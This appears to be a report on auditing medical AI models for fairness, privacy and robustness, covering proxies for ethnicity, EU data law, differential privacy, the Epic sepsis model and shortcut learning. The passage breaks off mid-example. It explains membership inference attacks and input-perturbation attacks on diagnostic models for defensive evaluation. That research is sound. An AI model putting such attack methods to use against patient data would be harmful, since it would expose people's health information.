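A proxy is a guess at group membership from other information. A common American method uses a patient's first name, surname and address to estimate the probability that the patient belongs to each racial group. The auditor then counts the patient partly towards each group, in proportion to these probabilities. Gosciak and colleagues tested the method on the patients whose race was missing at first. It identified Hispanic patients well (AUROC 0.94), but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less well (0.68). On average, it made the estimates for single groups more accurate, but it significantly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three of six conditions and tests.

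Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. The invented deterioration model has a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 70% in group B. Suppose that 30% of the ill patients whom a proxy puts in group B really belong to A, and that 10% of those it puts in A really belong to B. If these patients are otherwise typical of their true groups, the hospital will measure sensitivities of 79% and 73%, and report a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If they are not typical, the measured gap can be too small or too large. For example, patients with distinctively foreign names may need an interpreter more often than others in their group, and the model may miss them more often for that reason. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also warns that results based on proxies can differ from those for the true groups. Using a proxy does not avoid the privacy problem either, because the hospital then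 holds guesses about its patients' ethnicity, some of them wrong.

Aggregated statistics come in two forms. In the first, the hospital uses figures about the patient's neighbourhood, such as average income. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and Crase audited a model at UC Davis Health in California and found gaps between neighbourhoods and between ethnic groups. Neighbourhood figures can help find areas that a model serves badly, but they cannot show whether it serves Black and white patients on the same street equally well.

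In the second form, the hospital knows each patient's group but releases only totals. This protects patients only if the totals are large enough. A hospital might report that its model flagged 70 of 100 deteriorating patients in group B, and a week later 70 of 101. Anyone who knows which group B patient was new that week then knows that the patient deteriorated and that the model missed it. Gosciak and colleagues released results only for groups of more than 10 patients. Such a minimum can hide the small groups an audit needs to examine, for example older disabled women from one ethnic minority.

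A trusted third party can hold sensitive data such as ethnicity so that neither the hospital nor the developer has to. The hospital sends coded patient numbers, predictions and outcomes to the third party, which matches them to its own data and returns a table of error rates by group. This keeps ethnicity data from the developer, but the third party now holds both ethnicity and health data. It must also match patients correctly, and it will have no ethnicity data for patients who never gave it.

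Synthetic data are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. They are useful for checking that audit software works. *KAISEN* uses them this way, and states that its numbers come from its own generator and do not estimate any disparity among real patients. A more realistic generator has to learn from real records, so someone still needs data on ethnicity. If those records contain few patients from a group, the generator has little to learn about that group, however many artificial patients it produces. An audit on such data can therefore miss a failure that affects real patients.

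None of the four methods is a reliable substitute for asking patients and recording their answers promptly. Proxies and area figures can justify a closer look when they show a large gap. A small gap, or none, is much weaker evidence, because errors in the labels could have hidden a larger one.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits the use of special-category data unless an exception applies. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, according to the notes to *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Disability normally counts as health data. Sex and age are not on the list, so a hospital doesn't need an exception to use patients' sex to compare men with women, but it still needs a legal basis for using the health data in the comparison.

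One exception in Article 9 covers a "substantial public interest" that EU or national law recognises. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and *Recital 70* linked this permission to the public-interest exception. But the permission covered only providers, the companies that develop and market the systems. A hospital that wanted to test a model it had bought could not rely on it, even though the hospital had the patients and often the data.

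The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The first paragraph keeps the rule for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, such as hospitals, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where a bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

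- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
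- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission's proposal for the extension required only that the use of the data be "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in a joint opinion in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

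The new permission is voluntary for hospitals, since the second paragraph of Article 4a "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias under Article 10(2), though for AI in medical devices this duty will apply only from August 2028. They can already use Article 4a to prepare. Article 4a does not help when nobody has collected the data, and it doesn't oblige patients to answer questions about their origin.

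The conditions also affect the workarounds. An organisation must consider synthetic data first, but it can use real data if it can explain why synthetic data would not reveal the bias. The ban on access by other parties seriously hinders the use of a trusted third party. It may not apply to a contractor who works only on the hospital's instructions, but the article is unclear on this. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than yearly monitoring, which would need the same data again. A hospital that lawfully records ethnicity for patient care can keep that record and delete only the copy it made for the audit.

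The ban on sharing also appears to prevent hospitals from using Article 4a to pool records when each has too few patients from a small group. They can pool counts instead. If three hospitals find that a model flagged 25 of 35, 22 of 35 and 23 of 30 deteriorating patients in group B, they can add these up to 70 of 100 without exchanging records. The hospitals would need to define the groups and the outcome the same way and check that no count is small enough to identify a patient. The vendor could then receive the combined error rates without receiving any patient's ethnicity.

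## Does protecting privacy make predictions less accurate or less fair?

Pooling counts keeps patients' records private during an audit, but a model already trained on such records can reveal something about them. The strongest known protection adds random noise during training. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and can reduce it more for small groups of patients than for large ones. Accuracy has fallen modestly on large collections of chest X-rays, but much more on some smaller datasets.

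### Why removing names is not enough

A record without a name can still identify someone. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Private, fair and accurate*, cite earlier work in which software easily matched chest X-rays of the same person. Anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could therefore search for that patient in a supposedly anonymous collection and read the diagnoses attached to the match.

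Clinical notes have a similar weakness, since they may mention an unusual job or accident. *DP-IPI* (2026) tests software that rewrites hospital admission notes to hide such clues. Rewriting whole notes made them less useful for prediction, especially at strict privacy settings. Rewriting only the clues the software detected left the notes about as useful as before, but any clue it missed stayed in the text.

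A membership inference attack can reveal that a patient was in the training data, even if the attacker has no access to the dataset. It works because models tend to give more confident answers on cases they were trained on. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray and diagnosis runs the X-ray through the model and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained with and without the image.

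Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured this risk on public X-ray collections. They trained 200 models, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 models. For each X-ray they then compared the scores from the two sets of models. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that a model trained on the X-ray gives it a higher score than a model that was not is

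Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each set of scores, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An X-ray whose scores average 2 when it is included and 1 when it is left out, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, has a value of 0.92. A value of 0.5 would mean the attacker can only guess.

The attacker's success depended heavily on the model's design. A small neural network on top of a pretrained image model, trained for 30 passes through the data, gave the attacker an overall AUROC of 0.907. A simpler linear model reduced this to 0.694 and diagnosed just as well, and so did stopping the network after five passes. Patients with many or rare findings tended to be more exposed. Exposure had almost nothing to do with how clearly the images revealed a patient's sex, race or age. The test assumes a well-equipped attacker who has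 the patient's X-ray and diagnoses and can train many similar models.

Simple models can still reveal private information, however. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies which groups of patients the developers used to train LORIS, a model for cancer patients. Such a group may be one hospital's patients or people with one rare cancer. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, was particularly vulnerable.

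The harm from revealing that someone is in a model's training data depends on what the people in that data have in common. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the examples of mental health studies and addiction treatment, where being in the data is itself revealing. Being in the training data of a general deterioration model reveals little more than a hospital stay.

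*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) fairly objects that the usual tests can count an attack as successful even when it reveals nothing new about anyone's health. This happens, for example, if everyone in the test has lung cancer, including the people outside the training data. Some models also leak little. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that a model trained on health records revealed which records were in its training data.

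### When a trained model counts as personal data

The GDPR covers information about people whom someone could identify by means "reasonably likely" to be used. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models. It concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case and expect the developer to document the evidence.

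*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links the legal test to how many members an attacker can identify while mistaking very few non-members for members. In Askari and Golnari's worst case, the attacker identified 12.4% of members while mistaking 1 in 1,000 non-members for members. The board set no numerical limit, so it is unclear whether such a model would count as anonymous. If it did not, a hospital that shared it with another organisation would be sharing health data and would need a legal basis.

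### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one patient's record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training process that includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results, the process must satisfy

Pr[M(D)∈S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)∈S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Whatever an attacker sees in the model would then have been almost as likely without the patient's record, up to the factor e^ε. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, means stronger protection. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability of exceeding the limit. Developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records.

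At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 2,981. The table shows how sure an attacker could become that a patient was in the training data, ignoring δ.

| Attacker's estimate beforehand | Highest estimate afterwards, ε = 1 | Highest estimate afterwards, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.97% |

The formula behind these figures describes the worst case, in which ε = 8 offers very little protection. The noise in private training protects patients better than that. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, calculate that at ε = 8 an attacker who has narrowed the search to 18 equally likely people has at most a 50% chance of picking the right one.

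The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' X-ray study, ε applies to each image, and the average patient had about four. The standard calculation for a whole patient multiplies ε by the number of images, so a patient with four has a much weaker guarantee than the published figure.

Differential privacy in training does not protect what clinicians later type into a language model. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) tested medical language models by placing sensitive details in their input. Several gave clinically useful answers that also revealed a large share of those details.

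### How private training works, and why small groups can lose most

A neural network learns by correcting its errors. For each patient, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to change the model to reduce the error for that patient. A large error usually produces a large gradient. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of patients, changes the model slightly and moves on to the next batch. Private training adds some steps:

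1. The program calculates each patient's gradient g separately.
2. It clips large gradients. If the size of g exceeds a limit C, the program multiplies g by C divided by that size.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the number of patients in the batch and updates the model.
4. It keeps a running account of the privacy spent and stops when the total reaches the chosen ε.

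Clipping limits each patient's influence, and the noise hides what remains. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 0.8 is unchanged and one of size 4 is scaled down to 1. Suppose a batch contains 90 patients from group A and 10 from group B, and the model still makes large errors on group B because it has learned from few such patients. Suppose also that the gradients within each group point the same way, so their sizes add up.

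| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the batch | 90 | 10 |
| Size of each gradient | 0.8 | 4 |
| Size after clipping | 0.8 | 1 |
| Group's total before clipping | 72 | 40 |
| Group's total after clipping | 72 | 10 |
| Noise of size 5, as a share of the clipped total | 7% | 50% |

Before clipping, group B's large errors partly made up for its small numbers. Clipping removes most of that effect, and the same amount of noise then obscures half of group B's signal but little of group A's. In ordinary training, the developer could count each group B patient four times, but private training rules this out because each patient would then have four times the permitted influence.

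### What experiments with images found

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that private training can reduce accuracy more for groups with less training data. They trained a model to read handwritten digits, using only 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. The model read 97% of the 8s correctly without private training, but only 77% with it, at ε = 6.23. Accuracy on the 2s fell only from 99% to 98%. Private training combines gradient clipping with added noise. Either one alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. In another test, with 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces.

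Those experiments used no medical data, but two other teams used medical scans. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on 153,502 chest X-rays from Aachen and, separately, trained models to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 abdominal CT scans from Munich. Berrada and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used two American chest X-ray collections, CheXpert (about 224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (about 377,000). The table shows each model's AUROC.

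| Data | Without privacy | ε of about 8 | ε of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen X-rays (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Munich CT scans (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| CheXpert X-rays (Berrada and colleagues) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays (Berrada and colleagues) | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Private training reduced predictive performance by at most 0.023 at the looser privacy setting and by up to 0.047 at the stricter one. In Aachen, it also took about ten times as long as non-private training.

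Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the Aachen model was 0.3 percentage points less accurate for men than for women without privacy protection, and 1.4 points less accurate at ε = 0.29. Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the images, but they had an accuracy advantage of 4 points without privacy protection and 7 points at ε = 0.29. The shortfall for patients aged 80 and over shrank from 2.7 points to 1.6.

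The CT model was less stable. At ε = 0.29, its accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 points lower than for the others, but this gap disappeared when ε was about 2 or higher. The group had only 79 test scans, so the gap amounts to seven or eight patients.

Berrada and colleagues divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race. The gaps in AUROC between these groups were not systematically larger at ε = 8 than without privacy protection, though results for the smallest groups varied more. AUROC does not depend on an alert threshold, so groups with equal AUROCs can still differ in sensitivity at the threshold a hospital uses. Accuracy has a different weakness, because it combines missed cases and false alarms in one number.

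Most hospitals use models trained elsewhere, so in *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2023) trained models at one institution and tested them at others. They used more than 590,000 X-rays from five institutions in Vietnam, the United States, Germany and Spain. Training with differential privacy, at ε of about 1, lowered the average AUROC at outside institutions by at most 0.02. Moving a model to a new institution lowered AUROC far more, by between 0.06 and 0.18, with or without differential privacy.

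Private training changed the results for women and men by 0.02 or less. The largest average difference by age was 0.04, among 149 Vietnamese patients aged 70 or over. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but that does not prove they were zero. The drop in AUROC for an enlarged heart, from 0.83 to 0.81, was statistically significant.

### Health records, speech and language models

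Results outside radiology are less encouraging. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. In one study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% without privacy to 61% at ε = 10 and 43% at ε = 3. The accuracy of a model that detected speech disorders fell from 99% to 95% at ε = 7.5 and 88% at ε = 0.9, and the losses were uneven across age groups. In a study of tabular health data, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.92 at ε = 10 and 0.70 at ε = 1.

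Only five of the 74 studies examined fairness. Tayebi Arasteh led three of the five and is also an author of the review, so much of the evidence on fairness comes from one research group. The review also found that many studies omit δ or test only one value of ε.

*PrivMedChat* (2026), one of a few newer tests on language models, reports on the private training of a medical chatbot. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real medical dialogue; lower scores are better. Perplexity was 37.3 before any medical training, 20.0 after ordinary training and between 24.3 and 25.3 after private training, so private training kept most of the benefit.

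On a test of medical questions, however, the private models leaned towards the most common answer, while the ordinary ones gave balanced answers. This resembles what happened to the 8s, since a model that has learned little about rare cases does better by guessing the common one. A private chatbot at ε = 7 had the best overall score for answer quality, but unlike the ordinary chatbot, it was also trained on human preferences, so the advantage may be unrelated to privacy.

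*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compares ways to train a small model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes. The most promising was to train a larger model privately, then train the small one on its output. The small model keeps the larger one's privacy guarantee because it never uses the real notes. The choice of method substantially affected accuracy, beyond the effect of ε.

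### Why the results differ

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement. Berrada and colleagues give a rule of thumb for private training:

ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

B is the number of patients in a batch, T the number of training steps, σ the amount of noise and N the number of patients in the dataset. With ten times as many patients, a developer can reach the same ε with a tenth of the noise. This fits the results at ε = 0.29, where AUROC fell by 0.13 on the small CT dataset but by only 0.07 on the Aachen X-rays.

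Pretraining helps too, because a model that can already interpret images has less to learn from the private data. The Aachen model was pretrained on 210,652 public chest X-rays, and Berrada and colleagues' models on 14 million ordinary pictures. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that pretraining mainly helped under-represented groups. But it does not always prevent a gap between groups. The 2019 face model was pretrained and still had one. The privacy guarantee also does not cover people in the pretraining data, which matters if they are patients.

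Groups also differ in size and in how hard their images are to classify. The smaller group supplied 1 in 60 training images in the face experiment, while women supplied a third of those in Aachen. Patients under 30 were a small group, but their X-rays are usually easier to read. Across diagnoses in Aachen, the loss of accuracy was unrelated to the number of images and was largest for conditions that the ordinary model diagnosed less accurately.

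Group effects depend only partly on the value of ε. The medical imaging studies found clear effects mainly at ε of about 1 or below, whereas the digit experiment found a large one at ε = 6.23.

The reassuring results therefore apply to large X-ray collections and to groups that have thousands of images or whose images are easy to read. They provide little evidence about a hospital with 100 patients from a group that is hard to diagnose. Such a hospital should ask the developer for each group's sensitivity with and without private training, at the alert threshold the hospital plans to use.

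### Can a model be both private and exactly fair?

Rachel Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that strict forms of privacy and fairness are incompatible. According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021), they showed that a model that satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and has exactly equal sensitivity in every group can be no more accurate than one that gives every patient the same answer.

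Under the inequality with δ = 0, changing one record can make a result less likely but never impossible. Changing records one at a time can turn any hospital's dataset into any other of the same size, so any model that training could produce from one dataset, it could also produce from all the others. If training must always produce a fair model, every model it could produce must therefore be fair at every imaginable hospital. But a model that flags some patients and not others would be unfair at a hospital where most of the ill patients in group B were of the kind it misses, so only a model that flags everyone or no one meets the requirement.

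The problem remains even if a model is allowed a small gap in sensitivity. According to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), Agarwal extended the proof in 2020 to models that must keep the gap below a limit. However, the argument fails if δ is slightly above zero, or if training may occasionally produce an unfair model.

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two methods that combine a small δ with equal error rates. These methods can lose less accuracy if the model may use a patient's group when making predictions, though using race in this way may itself count as discrimination. Some conflict between privacy and fairness remains even with a small δ. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, in its mathematical setting, private models that are accurate overall are less accurate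 for some groups than for others, and that under very strict privacy, making a model fairer makes it less accurate.

A hospital loses little by giving up exact equality, because with only 100 cases from group B it could not tell a gap of zero from a gap of several points anyway.

Fairness measures can also reduce privacy. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that forcing a model to treat groups equally can weaken privacy for the people this is meant to help. A likely reason is that the model has to fit the few patients in a small group more closely.

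Other fairness methods avoid this problem. Askari and Golnari removed most of the easily readable traces of age, sex and race from their image data. In one model, the share of ill patients wrongly classified as healthy had been 16.7 percentage points higher among patients under 40 than in the largest age group. This gap fell to 5.4 points, while the attacker's AUROC barely changed, from 0.698 to 0.700. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02, and results for patients aged 80 and over went from slightly better than those for the largest age group to slightly worse. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered few fairness methods and did not test them together with differential privacy.

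### What federated learning protects

Federated learning usually relies on a central server, which sends the model to each hospital, averages the changes that come back and sends out the new version. The records stay at the hospitals, so there is no central copy to steal or misuse.

The changes can still reveal information about patients, because each hospital calculates them from its records. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed training images from such changes. Encryption can hide each hospital's changes from the server. But neither federated learning nor encryption limits what the finished model reveals, so membership inference remains possible. To limit that risk, the hospitals or the server must also add noise, which poses the same risk to small groups as before.

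In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), Wasif, Chen and colleagues tested such combinations on several datasets, including 4,320 MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They divided the scans among 50 simulated hospitals. In one version, some hospitals had mostly Alzheimer's patients and others mostly healthy people. They conclude that encryption produces more equal results across hospitals than noise does, but requires more computation. They defined fairness as similar results across hospitals, so they did not test whether women or ethnic minorities fared worse.

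The study's figures are also unreliable. The text says that a larger ε makes results more equal, but in one table for handwritten digits, inequality rises from 0.015 at ε = 2 to 0.073 at ε = 8. For the unevenly divided MRI scans, one method's inequality rises and then falls as ε grows. Some results for the MRI scans are identical to those for credit card fraud, which suggests a copying error. Membership attacks on the MRI models scored between 0.81 and 0.94 with encryption and between 0.66 and 0.71 with noise. Lower scores with noise are expected, but the paper's formula for the score cannot give a value above 0.5.

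Federated learning could still ease the conflict between privacy and fairness. Several hospitals together have more patients from group B than any one of them alone. By Berrada and colleagues' rule of thumb, a larger total number of patients also means that the same ε needs less noise, provided that the server adds the noise once to the combined changes. If each hospital has to add its own noise because it does not trust the server, the total noise is greater and much of this advantage disappears.

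## How does robustness help or hurt fairness and privacy?

In X-ray experiments by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, moving a model to a new institution lowered its AUROC several times as much as private training did. Such losses rarely affect all patient groups equally, so a less robust model is often also less fair. But one common way of making models robust can widen the gaps between groups and reveal more about the patients in the training data.

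### Three kinds of robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or conditions in a model's training data and those present when the model is used. It can occur between hospitals or over time within one hospital, for example when the laboratory replaces a test. Shift over time is called drift.

Noisy or missing inputs alone can cause errors. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, describe a system that recognises physical activity from two motion sensors. Its accuracy can drop drastically if one sensor loses its connection. Labels can also be noisy. In one of their studies, some participants recorded an activity as "typing" while others recorded it as "studying".

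The two main kinds of deliberate attack are slightly altering a patient's data so that the model gets the diagnosis wrong, and tampering with the training records, which is known as poisoning.

Distribution shift matters most in daily use because it affects every hospital that buys a model, even when no one intends harm. *Clinical AI in Radiology* cites a review of 83 studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a lot. Missing inputs are also routine. Attacks matter less because an attacker needs a motive and access to the images or records, and someone with that access could usually do harm in simpler ways.

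### The Epic sepsis model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The test covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of flagged stays involved sepsis. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

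Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. One of the researchers called that definition imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order adds little.

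*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the first version's AUROC in outside tests as 0.47 to 0.83, an even wider range than Patel and colleagues found. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The hospitals with the sickest patients therefore had the least reliable warnings, which is also a fairness problem that an audit within a single hospital could not reveal.

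In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
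|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, where the first had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital also cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have identified fewer than 60% of its cases.

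The last row of the table concerns missing inputs. The model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this left 70% of cases, and the model could flag 60% of those, or 42% of all cases. Patients at hospitals with slow laboratories may therefore benefit less from the same software.

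Wong and colleagues also compared the model's AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major gap. However, they did not report each group's sensitivity at the score that triggers an alert. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so they could not count patients whose sepsis both the staff and the model had missed.

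By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Shortcuts that track the hospital or the group

In shortcut learning, a model relies on features that correlate with a disease in the training data but have no clinical connection to it. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a pneumonia model that relied partly on image characteristics specific to one hospital and became less reliable elsewhere. *Drop the shortcuts* cites research showing that COVID-19 models could exploit markers printed on X-rays.

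A model can also use a patient's group as a shortcut. Suppose that, at the training hospital, enlarged hearts are common in patients over 80 and rare in those under 40. A model that can estimate age from an X-ray may raise the scores of older patients and lower those of younger ones. It will then miss more young patients with enlarged hearts, and the harm will be greater at a hospital that treats many such patients.

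*ShortKit-ML* combines 13 methods for detecting shortcuts because none is reliable in every situation. Three of the 13 always flagged a shortcut in test data that contained none.

### Does a fair model stay fair at another hospital?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or the absence of any finding. Some training methods were designed to remove shortcuts based on age, sex or race.

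The researchers measured how much a model had picked up about patients' race, age and sex by freezing its internal features and training an add-on to predict each of these from them. Models with more of this information tended to have larger gaps in missed diagnoses between groups, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the reported examples. The gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points.

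Removing shortcuts worked well on other X-rays from Boston. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and some methods of removing shortcuts closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. But among models that predicted the absence of any finding, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as expected from the proofs on fairness measures.

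Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but the same did not hold for fairness. In five of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, the link was positive but weak.

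One model went the other way, from California to Boston. It identified patients with no findings, and in California it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often. In Boston it was less accurate for both, but especially for women. It wrongly cleared ill women 3.9 percentage points more often than in California, and ill men 0.8 points more often.

Only the Boston collection and one dataset from Stanford record race, so the results for race draw on fewer hospitals than the results for age and sex.

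A hospital usually must choose a model before it has test results from its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that, on average, choosing the model with the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. They also recommend monitoring results for each group once a model is in use.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that demographic information causes the gaps. Using 230,697 images from the same Boston collection, Kim, Kim and colleagues removed the part of each model's internal features that a linear formula could predict from a given patient characteristic, then retrained the last step of the diagnosis.

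| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Loss of diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models could recognise sex and race but barely used them in this linear sense. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the racial gap in AUROC, which averaged 0.069. The gap followed differences in how common the findings were. A more flexible model could still recover sex and race after the removal, so hidden shortcuts remain possible. The study also covers only one hospital.

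Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, object to removing demographic information altogether. If a model's internal features have the same distribution in both groups, it must flag the same share of each. When the disease is more common in one group, this leads to errors:

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Here e is the share of a group that the model misclassifies, and p is the share that has the disease. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all the errors may fall on one group.

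A developer can instead make the features match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This leads to equal error rates, and Parikh and colleagues prove that the match still holds at a hospital where the disease is more or less common. The proof assumes that, within each group, the disease looks the same at both hospitals, so a new scanner could still break the match. The method can also hide real differences in severity, or equalize error rates by making the model worse for the group it served best.

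In experiments by Parikh and colleagues, most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information properly. They suggest that this failure explains some of the benefits that earlier studies reported. Choosing a model that encodes little demographic information is therefore at most a rule of thumb for a hospital with no local results, and it doesn't replace testing the model's sensitivity for each group on the hospital's own patients.

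Demographic bias persists in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text and found that it underdiagnosed women, younger patients and Black patients. The gaps appeared across five datasets and were larger than the gaps in radiologists' diagnoses.

### Why adversarial training can widen gaps

Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated input by attacking it during training:

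1. For each patient in a batch, the program finds a small change to the input that increases the model's error as much as possible.
2. It applies the change, which must stay within a set limit, and keeps the correct diagnosis as the label.
3. It updates the model to reduce the error on the changed inputs.
4. It repeats the process with new changes, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

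In symbols, the program looks for the model settings θ that minimise

average of max L(θ; x + d, y), where ‖d‖ ≤ r

Adversarial training reduces a model's error in predicting the correct diagnosis when a patient's input is changed within a set limit. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* (Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which small changes to images reduced a model's accuracy from 90% to 27%, and adversarial training raised it to about 97%.

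This protection can harm patients whose disease is hard to see. In the invented example below, a model flags any shadow on a scan that is wider than a threshold. Every healthy patient has a harmless mark 2 mm wide, and an attacker can change any width by up to 1 mm.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients (2 mm mark) | 100 | 100 |
| Ill patients with a clear shadow (6 mm) | 90 | 50 |
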